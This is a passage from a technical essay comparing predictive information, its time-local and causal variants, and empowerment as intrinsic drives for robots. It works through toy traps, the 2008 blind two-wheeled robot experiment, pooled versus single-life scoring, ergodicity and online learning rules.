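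Biehl and colleagues' version of PI scores a sequence of actions fixed in advance, so the agent can't toss a coin to choose each action. If the agent knows how the room works, every plan there scores zero, while the slipping carousel still scores 0.48 bits with the same short window, so an agent that chose by this score would get on the carousel. Ignorance can also raise the score, because the calculation averages over the agent's beliefs about the world. If the agent doesn't know which way a deterministic carousel turns, the next picture will reveal the direction and so help to predict the one after it. This adds 1 bit to the score until the agent finds out.

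Most robots have continuous sensors, for which small amounts of noise matter more. According to *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, the usual approximation of TiPI assumes small Gaussian noise. Suppose a deviation in one sensor channel carries over to the next step, multiplied by a factor a. If fresh noise of the same size is added at each step, TiPI over two steps is ½ log₂(1 + a²) bits, regardless of how small the noise is. A sensor stuck at one value with fresh noise has a = 0 and scores zero. If a turntable carries each deviation over at full size, a = 1 and the score is half a bit per channel. A trap that keeps a robot moving smoothly can therefore keep a positive TiPI even when the noise is tiny.

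### Counting only what the agent causes

PI favours the carousel because its formula contains the probabilities of readings but not of actions. The probability of going from one reading to the next is an average over whatever actions the agent takes,

p(s′ | s) = Σₐ p(a | s) p(s′ | s, a),

where s is the present reading, s′ the next one and a the action. This is why the robot on the turntable had the same PI as the one that drove itself. To tell such cases apart, a measure has to include the actions.

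In *On the Causal Structure of the Sensorimotor Loop*, Ay and Zahedi (2014) use the term "passive observer" for an agent whose actions never affect the world. They adapt PI's mathematics to causes by replacing observation with intervention, written do(a). They consider what would follow if the action were set to a, rather than what follows when the agent happens to take it. Suppose the agent on the carousel always waves at the red picture and the blue picture always comes next. Waving then predicts blue perfectly, but making the agent wave at another time would not bring up the blue picture.

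An agent can work out some of these effects from its own data, without carrying out the interventions. Ay and Zahedi show that p(s′ | do(a)) is the average of the agent's world model, p(s′ | c, a), over the controller's internal states c, weighted by how often each occurs. The proof requires the agent to have some chance of taking every action in every internal state, so it doesn't cover an agent that follows a fixed routine. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Prediction and Deliberative Decision Making* (Ay and Ghazi-Zahedi, 2011) adds that the prediction quality of an optimal world model is closely related to PI. A good world model is therefore useful for both drives, but PI doesn't reward the agent for using it to separate its own effects from the world's.

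*Quantifying Morphological Computation* (Zahedi and Ay, 2013) defines a causal counterpart of one-step PI for agents without memory. This causal flow measures how much the next reading would change if one altered the present reading and left the world as it was. The altered reading can affect the next one only through the action it triggers. On the carousel the action does nothing, so the causal flow is zero. It is 2 bits for an agent that goes round the free room in a fixed order. An agent that maximized this flow would choose the room, as an empowerment maximizer does.

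The definitions also imply that this flow can't exceed the average one-step empowerment. Zahedi and Ay show that the flow from reading to next reading is never larger than the flow from action to next reading. The second flow is averaged over all states and uses the agent's actual action probabilities, whereas empowerment uses the probabilities that maximize the flow in each state. So if one-step empowerment is zero in every state, the causal flow is zero too.

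The causal flow can also be zero even when the agent has plenty of control. On the ring of four tiles, the robot's actions are relative to its current tile: stay, step clockwise or step anticlockwise. If the robot is equally likely to start on any tile, every action is equally likely to end on each of the four colours. The flow is therefore zero for a robot that always steps clockwise, even though its empowerment is 1.58 bits. Chen and Prokopenko describe the same problem with a version of empowerment that averages over states before measuring influence.

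One way to avoid this is to hold the present reading fixed and measure how much knowing the action improves the prediction of the next reading, I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ). The table compares all four measures in bits.

| Situation | One-step PI | Causal flow from reading to next reading | Information added by the action | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carousel with eight pictures | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
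| Slipping carousel | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free room, fixed order | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Free room, random actions | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring, always clockwise | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Ring, random actions | 0.42 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Zahedi and Ay note that one-step empowerment is the information added by the action, maximized over action probabilities in a given state. Without that maximization, the information depends on how the agent actually behaves, and it is zero for any fixed rule because the reading already determines the action.

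This measure is better understood as a competitor to PI than as a corrected version of it. For any two successive readings and the action between them,

I(Sₜ, Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁) + I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ).

The first term on the right is one-step PI and the second is the information added by the action. In the table's ring examples, the left side is always 2 bits, because the reading and action together determine the next colour and all colours are equally common. Any increase in one term therefore reduces the other by the same amount. PI is highest when the robot repeats itself, and the action term is highest when it acts at random. An agent that maximized the action term over a long run would look for states where it has many distinguishable actions and then choose among them unpredictably. This keeps it off the carousel, but it has to keep using its options to score, unlike an empowerment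 maximizer, which scores for having options whether or not it uses them.

Conditioning on the action instead measures how much the present reading adds once the action is known. This makes the problem worse because it leaves only the world's contribution, which is 3 bits for an agent that sits still on the carousel and zero in the free room. Biehl and colleagues' planning score is also conditioned on actions, which is why the free room scored zero under it. Zahedi and Ay use a similar quantity to measure morphological computation, the part of a behaviour that comes from the body and surroundings instead of the controller. They also measure it by how little the actions affect the next state, and note that maximizing this second measure minimizes empowerment.

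Conditioning cannot fully replace intervention, as Ay and Zahedi show with two variables, X and Y. At each step, both take the opposite of Y's present value, with some chance of error. As that chance falls to zero, Y comes to determine X completely, but the information that Y adds to X's own past also falls to zero, because the two variables always agree and X's past is then enough for the prediction. The robot that always steps clockwise gets a zero for the same reason. Conditioning can also indicate influence where there is none. A passive observer's memory can improve the prediction of its next reading, beyond what its earlier readings allow, without causing anything.

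Later work extends the idea of direction to whole streams. According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), Capdepuy redefined empowerment in 2011 as directed information, which sums over time steps how much the actions so far tell us about the next observation beyond what earlier observations already show. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Abel, Bowling and colleagues generalize this quantity and also apply it in reverse, from observations to actions. They call the reverse quantity plasticity, which measures how much the agent's observations influence it, and prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. An agent on the carousel that names each picture as it passes has 3 bits of plasticity, all from the first picture, and no empowerment, so the influence runs entirely from the world to the agent.

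To reject the carousel but not the ring, PI must therefore be changed to isolate the effects of actions, do so separately for each state, and count actions that the agent could take but doesn't. With these three changes, it becomes one-step empowerment. Ay and Zahedi leave open how causal the objectives for learning robots should be, partly because an intervention can disturb the behaviour it is meant to measure. In the robot experiments at the end of their chapter, they maximize ordinary one-step PI.

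## A blind robot in an arena: where it explores and where it gets stuck

The carousel traps an agent because of how the world works, but a robot's own controller can also trap it. One of the experiments that brought PI into robotics shows how PI behaves in that case. In *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots*, Ay, Bertschinger, Der and colleagues (2008) simulated a two-wheeled robot in a rectangular arena with several obstacles. The blind robot senses only how fast each wheel is turning, so it notices a wall only when the wall changes that speed.

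### One number sets the behaviour

The controller feeds each wheel's speed back to that wheel's motor. If x is the present speed as a fraction of full speed, with backward speeds negative, the motor command is tanh(cx). The function tanh is S-shaped: it hardly changes small inputs, and it levels off at −1 and 1 for large ones. The number c is the strength of the feedback loop. The next speed is the command plus some noise,

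x′ = tanh(cx) + noise.

When c is below 1, every disturbance dies out. If noise pushes a wheel to 10% of full speed at c = 0.8, the wheel turns at about 8% one step later and 6.4% after two. The robot therefore only fluctuates around the same spot.

When c is above 1, a small disturbance grows until tanh levels off and stops the growth. Standing still is then unstable, and the wheel has two stable speeds, one forward and one backward. At c = 1.07, each is 43% of full speed. The stable speeds of two wheels combine in four ways, so the robot drives forward, drives backward, or spins on the spot in one of two directions.

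Noise can still flip a wheel from one stable speed to the other. Martius and colleagues compare this to a ball in a landscape with two valleys, where noise occasionally shakes the ball over the ridge between them. The average wait between flips grows exponentially with the height of the ridge, so a small change in c has a large effect. In this equation, the ridge is about four times as high at c = 1.15 as at c = 1.07, and about six times as high at c = 1.191. If the ridge makes the wait 4 times longer at c = 1.07, the wait becomes over 200 times longer at 1.15 and about 3,500 times longer at 1.191.

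Mathematicians call c = 1 a bifurcation point because the number of stable speeds changes there. In a noisy robot, nothing abrupt happens at that value, because the two valleys are at first too shallow to affect the ball much. The two directions of travel become distinct only at a somewhat higher c. Martius and colleagues call this the effective bifurcation point, where the wheel is "bistable but still sensitive to the noise".

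### How much predictive information the loop produces

For c below 1 and weak noise, tanh(cx) is close to cx, and one-step PI has a simple formula. Let the noise be Gaussian with variance σ². Over a long run the variance v of the wheel speed has to reproduce itself from one step to the next, so v = c²v + σ², which gives v = σ²/(1 − c²). Someone who knows the present speed is uncertain only about the noise. Someone who doesn't know it faces the full spread of speeds. For Gaussian variables, the difference between the two entropies is the logarithm of the ratio of the spreads:

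PI = log₂(√v / σ) = −½ log₂(1 − c²).

PI does not depend on the size of the noise. At c = 0.8 the speeds spread 1.67 times as widely as the noise, and PI is 0.74 bits. At c = 0.99 they spread about 7 times as widely, and PI is 2.83 bits. In a stronger loop the effect of each disturbance lasts longer, so disturbances pile up and the readings vary more without becoming harder to predict.

For c above 1, the same calculation works around each stable speed x if we replace c with L, the fraction of a small deviation that survives one step. This fraction is L = c(1 − x²), which is below 1 because tanh is flatter at x than at zero. The PI around one stable speed is −½ log₂(1 − L²).

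The two stable speeds then add up to one more bit. If the wheel spends half its time going forward and half going backward, and rarely changes direction, the present reading also shows which direction the next one will have. That is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so

PI ≈ 1 − ½ log₂(1 − L²).

The bit appears only if the readings used in the calculation include both directions. Reversals shrink it to 0.92 bits if the wheel has a 1% chance of reversing per step, and to 0.53 bits if the chance is 10%.

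The table gives the values from these formulas for one wheel.

| Loop strength c | Stable speeds (fraction of full speed) | Deviation surviving one step, L | PI around one stable speed (bits) | PI if the wheel visits both (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.74 | – |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 2.83 | – |
| 1.07 | ±0.43 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 2.03 |
| 1.15 | ±0.59 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| 1.191 | ±0.65 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 1.47 |

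The formulas hold only for weak noise, and they fail close to c = 1, where they rise without limit from both sides. If the noise were 10% of full speed, the formula for c = 0.99 would imply a spread of speeds equal to 70% of full speed. Tanh is far from a straight line at such speeds, so the real PI is lower than the formula gives.

The noise in this equation is the same whatever the loop does, so the unpredictability of the next reading, H(x′ | x), doesn't depend on c. Any change in PI must therefore come from the variety of the readings, and PI should peak at the c that spreads the wheel speeds most evenly. The speeds cluster around zero when c is below 1. They form two narrow clusters when c is far above 1, and moving those clusters further apart adds no entropy. The spread is most even when c is slightly above 1, where the two clusters have formed but still overlap. A wheel whose speeds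 are spread like that passes through zero fairly often, so in this loop the robot keeps changing direction at the c with the highest PI.

### Where the robot explores and where it gets stuck

Ay and colleagues compared predictive information (PI), the mutual information between past and future sensor values, with the robot's behaviour in its arena. They found that PI was highest for behaviour that was "both explorative and sensitive to the environment".

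The equation suggests why. With a weak loop, the robot only fluctuates on the spot. With c slightly above 1, it keeps its direction long enough to cross open floor, but a collision can still turn it round.

The equation also implies that a robot with a stronger loop can get stuck. Once its wheels turn in opposite directions, it may keep rotating for a very long time.

One reason the robot gets stuck spinning is the higher ridge between the two speeds. The arena is probably another. A robot that drives straight soon hits a wall or an obstacle, which slows its wheels and gives them a chance to reverse, but one that spins in open space touches nothing, so only motor noise can end the spin.

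The rotation is an attractor, and it is a trap if leaving it takes longer than the robot can run. A single command to reverse one wheel would send the robot across the arena. As with the robot that circles in a corner, empowerment would not identify this trap, but PI can.

Getting stuck lowers PI only modestly, though. A wheel turning steadily forward produces the same readings whether the robot is spinning or driving across an empty plain, so those readings can't distinguish the two. A stuck wheel loses the one bit that encodes its direction. By the formulas above, at c = 1.15 a wheel that visits both stable speeds has a PI of about 1.59 bits, and a wheel stuck at one of them has 0.59.

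Over a whole run, the loss can be smaller still. Suppose the robot explores for the first third of a run, with each wheel going forward half of the time, and then spins until the end. One wheel goes forward for five sixths of the run, and the uncertainty about its direction is 0.65 bits instead of 1. Spinning for two thirds of the run therefore loses only about a third of a bit per wheel. A wheel that rarely reverses is easier to predict, so long stays lower PI only when one direction starts to dominate the record.

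So high PI and not getting stuck go together in this robot, but partly because of how it is built. Only c can vary, so the change that narrows the spread of speeds also raises the ridge. In a robot with more adjustable parts, one effect could occur without the other. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, warn that an increase in average PI alone does not show how a robot's behaviour has changed, because its body and surroundings determine the change. But their single two-wheel robot, with a freely learned policy for each wheel, reached about nine tenths of the maximum PI, mixed straight runs with rotations and eventually covered its arena.

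The position of the peak may also depend on how finely one measures. Martius and Olbrich (2015), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, point out that the PI of a continuous signal changes with the resolution of the measurement. For a system without noise, PI grows without limit as the bins get finer, because an exact reading of the present would contain unlimited information about the future. For a noisy system, PI settles at a finite value, but only once the bins are finer than the noise. In the single-robot experiment of Zahedi and colleagues, the behaviour that reached 92% of the maximum PI with four bins per wheel reached only 41% with 30, because the finer bins raised the maximum much more than they raised that behaviour's PI.

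### A learning rule that overshoots the peak

For PI to serve as a drive, the robot has to adjust c itself, but estimating PI again for every value of c it tries would take far too long. Ay and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that raises PI without measuring it.

The derivation starts from the linear formula for PI, −½ ln(1 − L²), whose slope with respect to L is L/(1 − L²). The factor 1/(1 − L²) equals 2 raised to the power of twice the PI in bits. It is always positive, so it changes how fast c moves but not the direction. Ay and colleagues conclude that the same holds for linear and linearized models in general, where the structure of the rule depends only on the dynamics and the value of PI affects only the learning rate. A robot can therefore leave out this factor, which would take a long time to estimate.

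What remains is simple. Zahedi and colleagues note that the 2008 rule is equivalent to homeokinesis, the older principle from which this work grew, and Martius and colleagues give the form that homeokinesis takes for a single wheel. At each step,

change in c = rate × (1/(2c) − x·a),

where x is the wheel speed and a = tanh(cx) is the motor command. The term 1/(2c) always pushes c up. The product x·a pulls it down, and the pull is stronger the faster the wheel turns. A robot that stands still feels only the push, so c rises past 1 and the robot starts to move. As it speeds up, the pull grows until the two terms balance.

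At a stable speed the command equals the speed, so the balance requires both x² = 1/(2c) and x = tanh(cx). When the noise is very weak, the rule's resting point is therefore c = 1.191, with the wheel at 65% of full speed.

The resting point lies above the peak of PI, which for weak noise is only slightly above c = 1. At c = 1.07 the rule still increases c, because 1/(2c) is 0.47 and x² is only 0.19. According to the two-speed formula, the rule, which is meant to raise PI, lowers it from about 2.03 to 1.47 bits between c = 1.07 and the resting point.

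The cause is a shortcut in the derivation. The rule calculates how a slightly larger c would change L if the wheel speed stayed the same. For a slow wheel, L would increase. But a larger c also moves the stable speed outwards, to a flatter part of tanh, which lowers L by more than the direct effect raises it. The rule also works around one stable speed at a time, so it leaves out the bit for direction and how long the wheel takes to reverse. A more flexible rule doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Zahedi and colleagues place no restriction on the form of the policy, but they acknowledge that their rule also leaves out the policy's effect on how often each reading occurs.

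Several of the people behind the 2008 rule have described its limits. Zahedi, Ay and Der write that it models the world as a deterministic function with added Gaussian noise, which was one reason they developed an alternative. Martius, Der and Ay say that nonlinearities make PI hard to evaluate, even in the one-dimensional system with two stable states from 2008. They nevertheless describe that system as converging to the effective bifurcation point. Whether c = 1.191 is such a point depends on the noise. With strong noise, a wheel at that setting still reverses now and then. With weak noise, it may keep one direction for longer than the observation lasts, and a robot whose c has settled at 1.191 under the rule would then be more likely to get stuck than one with c fixed at 1.07. The later rule of Martius and colleagues also brings c to about 1.2, but it adjusts a second parameter as well,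 which keeps switching the wheel from one direction to the other.

### Attractors without absorbing states

The experiment offers some support for the idea that maximizing PI helps an agent avoid attractors. PI was highest when the robot explored and responded to its surroundings. According to the equation, when noise is weak, an ideal maximizer of long-run PI would choose a loop strength slightly above 1, at which the robot still leaves its habits. The practical rule would raise the loop strength further, into a range where habits can last much longer.

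The experiment provides no evidence about absorbing states or closed sets, because the arena contained neither. It had walls and obstacles, but no pits, glue or one-way doors. The robot could leave any position with the right wheel commands, and the only consequence of a mistake was lost time.

If the floor had a hole in it, a robot that fell in and could no longer turn its wheels would have a PI of zero from then on, like the robot in the glue. But the robot could not use this to avoid the hole, because its wheels turn the same way next to a hole as anywhere else on the floor. Its best setting for PI, c = 1.07, would not protect it either. It would travel much further than at c = 0.8, where it would fluctuate near its starting point and might never reach the hole, so it would probably fall in sooner.

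## Irreversible choices scored over one life or over many

Researchers can calculate predictive information (PI) from one long run or from data pooled across many runs. If the agent can always get back to where it was, a long enough run gives the same value as the pool. After an irreversible choice, the two values can differ. For example, a robot stuck in a hole has a PI of zero from then on, unless researchers pool its readings with those of other robots.

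### A fork with two dead ends

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. One path ends at a tile covered in red glue and the other at one covered in blue glue. The agent is equally likely to take either path, and once it reaches a tile, it sees only that tile's colour.

If a researcher records two successive readings from each of many runs, half of the pairs are red-red and half are blue-blue. The next reading has 1 bit of uncertainty and the present reading removes all of it, so the one-step predictive information (PI) is 1 bit. Within any single run, the readings are all red or all blue, so the PI is 0. Empowerment is 0 on both tiles, whether it is scored over one run or many, because no action has any effect there.

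At the fork, an agent that can choose its path has 1 bit of empowerment. The pooled PI still includes that bit after the agent can no longer choose. It would be just as high if the wind had determined the path, though the agent would then never have had any empowerment.

### What pooling adds

The same calculation works for any closed sets of states that the agent can tell apart. Suppose that each run ends up in one closed set, that it is set c with probability p(c), and that no reading occurs in more than one set. Let C be the set, and let S and S′ be two successive readings after the agent has entered it. Then

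PI across runs = H(C) + Σ p(c) PI(c),

where PI(c) is the PI within set c. The proof takes two lines:

I(S; S′) = I(C, S; S′), because S already reveals C,

= I(C; S′) + I(S; S′ | C) = H(C) + Σ p(c) PI(c), because S′ reveals C too.

The sum is the average PI that the agents have inside their sets. H(C) is a bonus for the variety of places where they end up. Eight glue tiles of different colours, each equally likely, give a pooled PI of 3 bits, although every agent is stuck and sees nothing change. The free room with four readings allows at most 2 bits. An agent that maximized pooled PI would therefore spread its lives over the eight tiles.

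An agent that maximizes pooled PI would also choose some glue when a better place is available. Suppose the fork leads either to the free room, with a PI of 2 bits, or to a single glue tile of a fifth colour, with a PI of 0. If every run goes to the room, the pooled PI is 2 bits. Pooled PI is highest when the probability of each set is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its PI, which here means 4 to 1. The best policy therefore sends a fifth of all runs into the glue and scores log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, while the average PI within a run drops from 2 to 1.6 bits. The best share for the glue shrinks as the PI of the free region grows. For the hall with its 11-bit lap, it is one run in 2,049.

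Ball, Diakonova and MacKay (2010), in *Quantifying Emergence in terms of Persistent Mutual Information*, isolate the bonus by widening the gap between the past and the future. Most regularities fade across a long gap, leaving the entropy of which part of its world the system settled in. Their standard example is a magnet that cools and settles on one direction of magnetization. They call what remains a measure of "permanent choice", and point out that only many independent runs can reveal it. A perfectly regular cycle is an exception because its phase also lasts forever, so the carousel with eight pictures keeps its 3 bits across any gap.

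### Traps that look alike

The bonus changes when a single reading does not reveal which set the agent is in. Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, give the general form. Pooling adds

H(C) + H(C | past and future) − H(C | past) − H(C | future)

to the average PI within the sets. If the past and the future each reveal the set, the last three terms are zero and H(C) is left.

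Suppose two traps show only coin tosses, one with 90% heads and the other with 10%. Within each trap, PI is zero, as it is for any coin. When runs from both traps are pooled, a head makes another head more likely, because it suggests that the agent is in the first trap. The one-step PI is then 0.32 bits, and it approaches 1 bit with longer stretches of past and future. Pooling therefore removes one of PI's advantages, which is that traps showing only noise score zero.

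If the coin's bias can take any value, the pooled PI has no upper limit. It grows with the logarithm of the length of the stretches, gaining about 1 bit each time the length quadruples. Bialek and colleagues had earlier linked this kind of growth to how much there is to learn about a process. Crutchfield and Marzen trace it to each run using a single coin, chosen at the start. Once an agent trapped with one of these coins knows the coin's bias, it gets none of those bits from its own readings.

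Pooling can also lower PI, for example if the robot with dead motors sits on a turntable that turns clockwise in half the runs and anticlockwise in the other half. Within any one run, each colour determines the next, so one-step PI is 2 bits. Across runs, either neighbour may follow red, so one-step PI drops to 1 bit. The loss comes from using only one past reading. Two past readings reveal the direction, and the full PI across runs is 3 bits, 1 for the direction and 2 for the position.

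The table compares these worked examples, in bits. The empowerment column gives the one-step value after the choice, averaged over runs.

| Where the runs end up | One-step PI, runs pooled | Average one-step PI within a run | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two glue tiles, same colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two glue tiles, different colours | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight glue tiles, different colours | 3 | 0 | 0 |
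| Coin tosses with 90% or 10% heads | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Two carousels, each with eight pictures of its own | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Turntable, clockwise or anticlockwise | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Free room, fixed order | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Free room in four fifths of runs, glue in the rest | 2.32 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

### Restarted robots and parallel agents

The same bonus appeared in an experiment with the blind robot of 2008. Ay and colleagues restarted the robot at random, and some runs settled on forward and others on backward. Pooling the runs restored the bit for direction that a stuck wheel loses, giving the pool the same PI as a single wheel that reverses now and then. Pooled PI therefore cannot distinguish a robot that changes direction from a collection of robots that are each stuck.

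Some researchers want the variety that pooling rewards. In *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) train several agents in parallel, each in its own copy of a simulated world, to maximize the entropy of the states they visit as a group. This entropy splits into two parts, much as pooled PI does. The first is the average entropy of the individual agents, and the second measures how far each agent's visits differ from the group's. If m agents visit entirely separate regions, the second part is log₂ m bits.

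De Paola and colleagues tested this with up to six agents in small grids of 43 states, either two rooms joined by a corridor or a maze. The agents specialized, and together they covered more states than one agent that made the same number of trips. The group's data also let a separate learner reach more goals later. Pooling works well here because the aim is to collect data and a simulator can return every agent to the start. But the same objective would also reward six agents for ending up at the bottom of six different pits, if the pits were distinct enough and the agents could not learn to make their visits more varied in any other way.

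### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if an average over time along one run equals the average over many runs. In an ergodic world, one long enough life visits everything in the same proportions as many lives do. The fork is not ergodic, because a single life sees red either always or never, while the average over lives is one half. The glue is a trap because an agent in it can never sample the rest of the world, however long it runs, and this also breaks the equality between the two averages.

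*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, and on 1% of trips someone there wrecks the robot for good. A safe route takes 20 steps. On average, the robot's next trip earns about 89 points by the direct route and 80 by the safe one. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly end up destroyed, so its average reward over an endless future is zero.

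When the score is a sum of points, averaging over lives eventually accounts for the danger, because destroyed robots earn nothing on later trips. From the 23rd trip on, the safe route has the higher expected total. Pooled PI lacks this correction. Robots stuck in a distinctive trap keep contributing to H(C), so getting stuck can raise the score.

A trap doesn't always break ergodicity. If every run ends in the same glue tile, the average over one life and the average over many agree in the long run, at zero. Ergodicity can also fail without a trap. Baumann and colleagues describe a gambler who stakes everything, round after round, on a coin that adds 50% to the stake or takes away 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round, but a win and a loss together leave only 90% of the original amount, so nearly every gambler's wealth shrinks towards zero. The case that matters for PI is a world with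 several closed sets, where different lives end in different sets.

Attractors are harder to classify, because even a rare escape makes a process technically ergodic. Suppose the agent on the red or blue tile has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of slipping to the other. Over an endless run, it spends half its time on each colour, and the one-step PI is within 0.0001 bits of 1 bit, the same as in the pool. An agent whose battery lasts a thousand steps will almost certainly see only one colour and have a PI of 0. A single-run score therefore has to be calculated over the agent's actual lifetime.

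### One trial or infinitely many

The same problem arises with other objectives in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a score. The usual objective is a sum of rewards. Its average depends only on how often, on average, the agent visits each state, so averaging the visits and then computing the score gives the same result as scoring each trial and then averaging the scores. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the order matters for objectives that are not sums of this kind. Researchers usually average the visits over infinitely many imagined trials and then compute the score, even when the agent will have only one trial.

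The entropy of visited states, for example, is 1 bit at the fork when computed over the pooled runs and 0 when computed within each run. Their list also includes skill discovery, which is the aim of the methods that reward effective empowerment. One-step PI is not on the list, but it is also a curved function of frequencies, namely the frequencies of pairs of readings.

Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference between scoring one run and scoring many pooled runs fades when runs are infinitely long. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, show that this is true for long-run averages only if all runs end up in the same closed set of states. Their counterexample is a fork leading to two absorbing states, scored by the sum of the squared visit frequencies, which is lower when visits are spread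 more evenly. If both states are equally likely, the pooled score is 0.5, but every single endless run scores 1.

They also added a little noise, so that any state could lead to any other. The difference then disappeared for long-run averages, as it does for the slippery tiles. It remained for scores that give less weight to later steps, because those scores depend mostly on the early part of the run.

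Pooling a few runs restores most of the bonus. Two runs of the fork end on different colours half of the time, so pooling them gives an expected one-step PI of 0.5 bits. Pooling ten runs gives 0.92 bits. A laboratory that restarts its robot a few times and merges the logs is in effect using the many-lives score, perhaps without realizing it.

### The score a designer would need

PI counts against an irreversible choice only if the designer computes it separately for each life and then averages the results. The score must also concentrate on the time after the choice, because a record that covers the time before and after a fall mixes the two, much as pooling mixes runs. With this scoring, the two-colour fork is worth 0 bits, and the agent that can choose between the free room and the glue always chooses the room.

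The time-local version of PI (TiPI) doesn't settle the matter, because it gives a high score to the moment of an unpredictable, irreversible choice and a score of 0 one step later. Martius and colleagues introduced it because a developing robot has no stable long-run statistics from which to compute ordinary PI. They fix the state at the start of a short window and imagine many runs from there, each with different noise. If the window starts at the fork and lasts two steps, half of the runs end on red and half on blue, and the score is 1 bit. If it starts on a glue tile, the runs are all alike and the score is 0. Their robots use an approximation based on how small deviations from the actual path grow. This approximation would not register two separate outcomes, but it does give a high score to places where small deviations grow quickly, and the edge between two pits is probably such a place.

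Scoring each life separately makes the best behaviour harder to find, because an agent that wants varied readings within one life has to remember what it has already seen. In one of Mutti and colleagues' tests, an agent had six steps in a world of three states. The best policy for a single trial used memory to visit all three states equally in every run, while the best policy for infinitely many trials chose at random in each state, so some of its runs visited some states more than others. Using memory takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four possible colours at each step, there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences of 100 steps.

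*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves that finding the best single-trial policy is NP-hard, even for smooth, convex objectives. This means no known method solves all such problems in a manageable time as they grow. The proof covers a broad class of objectives, so PI might be easier to maximize. The paper also offers a practical method that keeps a running tally of what the agent has done and searches a tree of possible futures before each step. With 4,000 search iterations per step, it beat the policy designed for infinitely many trials in eight of nine tests and matched it in the ninth.

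That method needs a simulator in which the agent can try an action and undo it. This is a serious requirement for irreversible choices, because an agent that learns only from its own readings finds out how the glue affects its score only after entering it, when a per-life score can no longer help it avoid the loss. Empowerment needs a model for the same reason. A designer who switches to per-life PI therefore gives up much of PI's practical advantage, which is that a robot can estimate it while running.

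The per-life score also leaves the carousel as attractive as before. The carousel's 3 bits come from within a single run, so an agent that maximizes PI life by life still prefers it to the free room. The designer gains protection against traps with constant or purely random readings, provided that the agent can foresee them.

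## Robots that learn online to raise predictive information

A robot that learns while it runs needs a score it can compute during the run. Time-local predictive information (TiPI) needs only a few time steps, and Martius and colleagues turned it into a rule that adjusts the robot's controller at every step. The rule makes small deviations grow, which weakens any behavior the robot has settled into. It can therefore get the robot out of attractors that the controller itself creates, but only while the motors still affect the sensors.

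### Making small deviations grow

The robot has two small neural networks. The controller turns sensor readings into motor commands. The forward model predicts the next readings from the present readings and commands. At each time step, the robot

1. takes its readings from two steps ago and uses the forward model to predict the next two sets of readings,
2. subtracts these predictions from what it actually sensed, which gives one deviation after one step and another after two,
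3. changes the controller so that the first deviation would have led to a larger second one, and
4. corrects the forward model to reduce its prediction error.

The third step is an attempt to raise TiPI. For weak Gaussian noise, the score in nats is

TiPI = ½ ln |Σ| − ½ ln |D|,

where D is the covariance matrix of the one-step prediction errors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the deviations at the end of the window. The determinants |Σ| and |D| measure how widely the deviations and the errors spread. In a window of one step the two matrices are equal and the score is always zero, so two steps is the shortest window that gives the rule anything to work with.

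The rule raises the first term and leaves out the second. Martius and colleagues assume that the prediction errors are noise that the controller can't influence. They justify this by saying that their controllers are simple and so tend to produce predictable movements. If a movement made the readings noisier, the true TiPI might fall, but the rule wouldn't account for this.

For a single wheel, the score depends only on L, the fraction of a small deviation that survives one step, also called the gain of the loop. After two steps the variance of the deviation is 1 + L² times that of the noise. The size of the noise cancels, which leaves the formula already used for the turntable, here in nats:

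TiPI = ½ ln(1 + L²).

This score has no upper limit.

Martius and colleagues avoid calling the rule learning, because the controller usually never settles on a final behaviour. They call it "exploration dynamics".

### A wheel that reverses itself

The clearest example is the wheel of the blind robot with one addition, a bias h that pushes the motor command in one direction. The command is a = tanh(cx + h), where x is the wheel speed and c the strength of the feedback loop. At each step, the rule makes two changes:

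change in c = rate × γ × (1/(2c) − x·a)

change in h = −rate × γ × a

The factor γ = 2L²/(1 + L²) affects only the speed of the changes. Apart from this factor, the first line is the rule from 2008, which brings c to about 1.2 and can then leave a wheel turning in one direction for a very long time. The second line ends these long periods of turning in one direction.

While the wheel turns forward, a is positive, so h falls. The falling bias slows the wheel and moves it to a steeper part of the tanh curve, where deviations persist longer, so L and the score rise. If we picture the wheel's state as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, the bias tilts the landscape and makes the ball's valley shallower until it disappears. The ball then rolls into the other valley, and the wheel reverses. Now a is negative, so h rises, and the same thing happens in the opposite direction. Martius and colleagues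 call this a self-induced hysteresis oscillation. Hysteresis means that the wheel's direction depends on its history as well as on the present bias.

The table follows one cycle for c = 1.2, calculated from these equations for weak noise and a slowly changing bias.

| Stage | Bias h | Wheel speed (fraction of full speed) | L | TiPI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, no bias | 0 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
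| Forward, as its valley disappears | −0.056 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Backward, after the jump | −0.056 | −0.73 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
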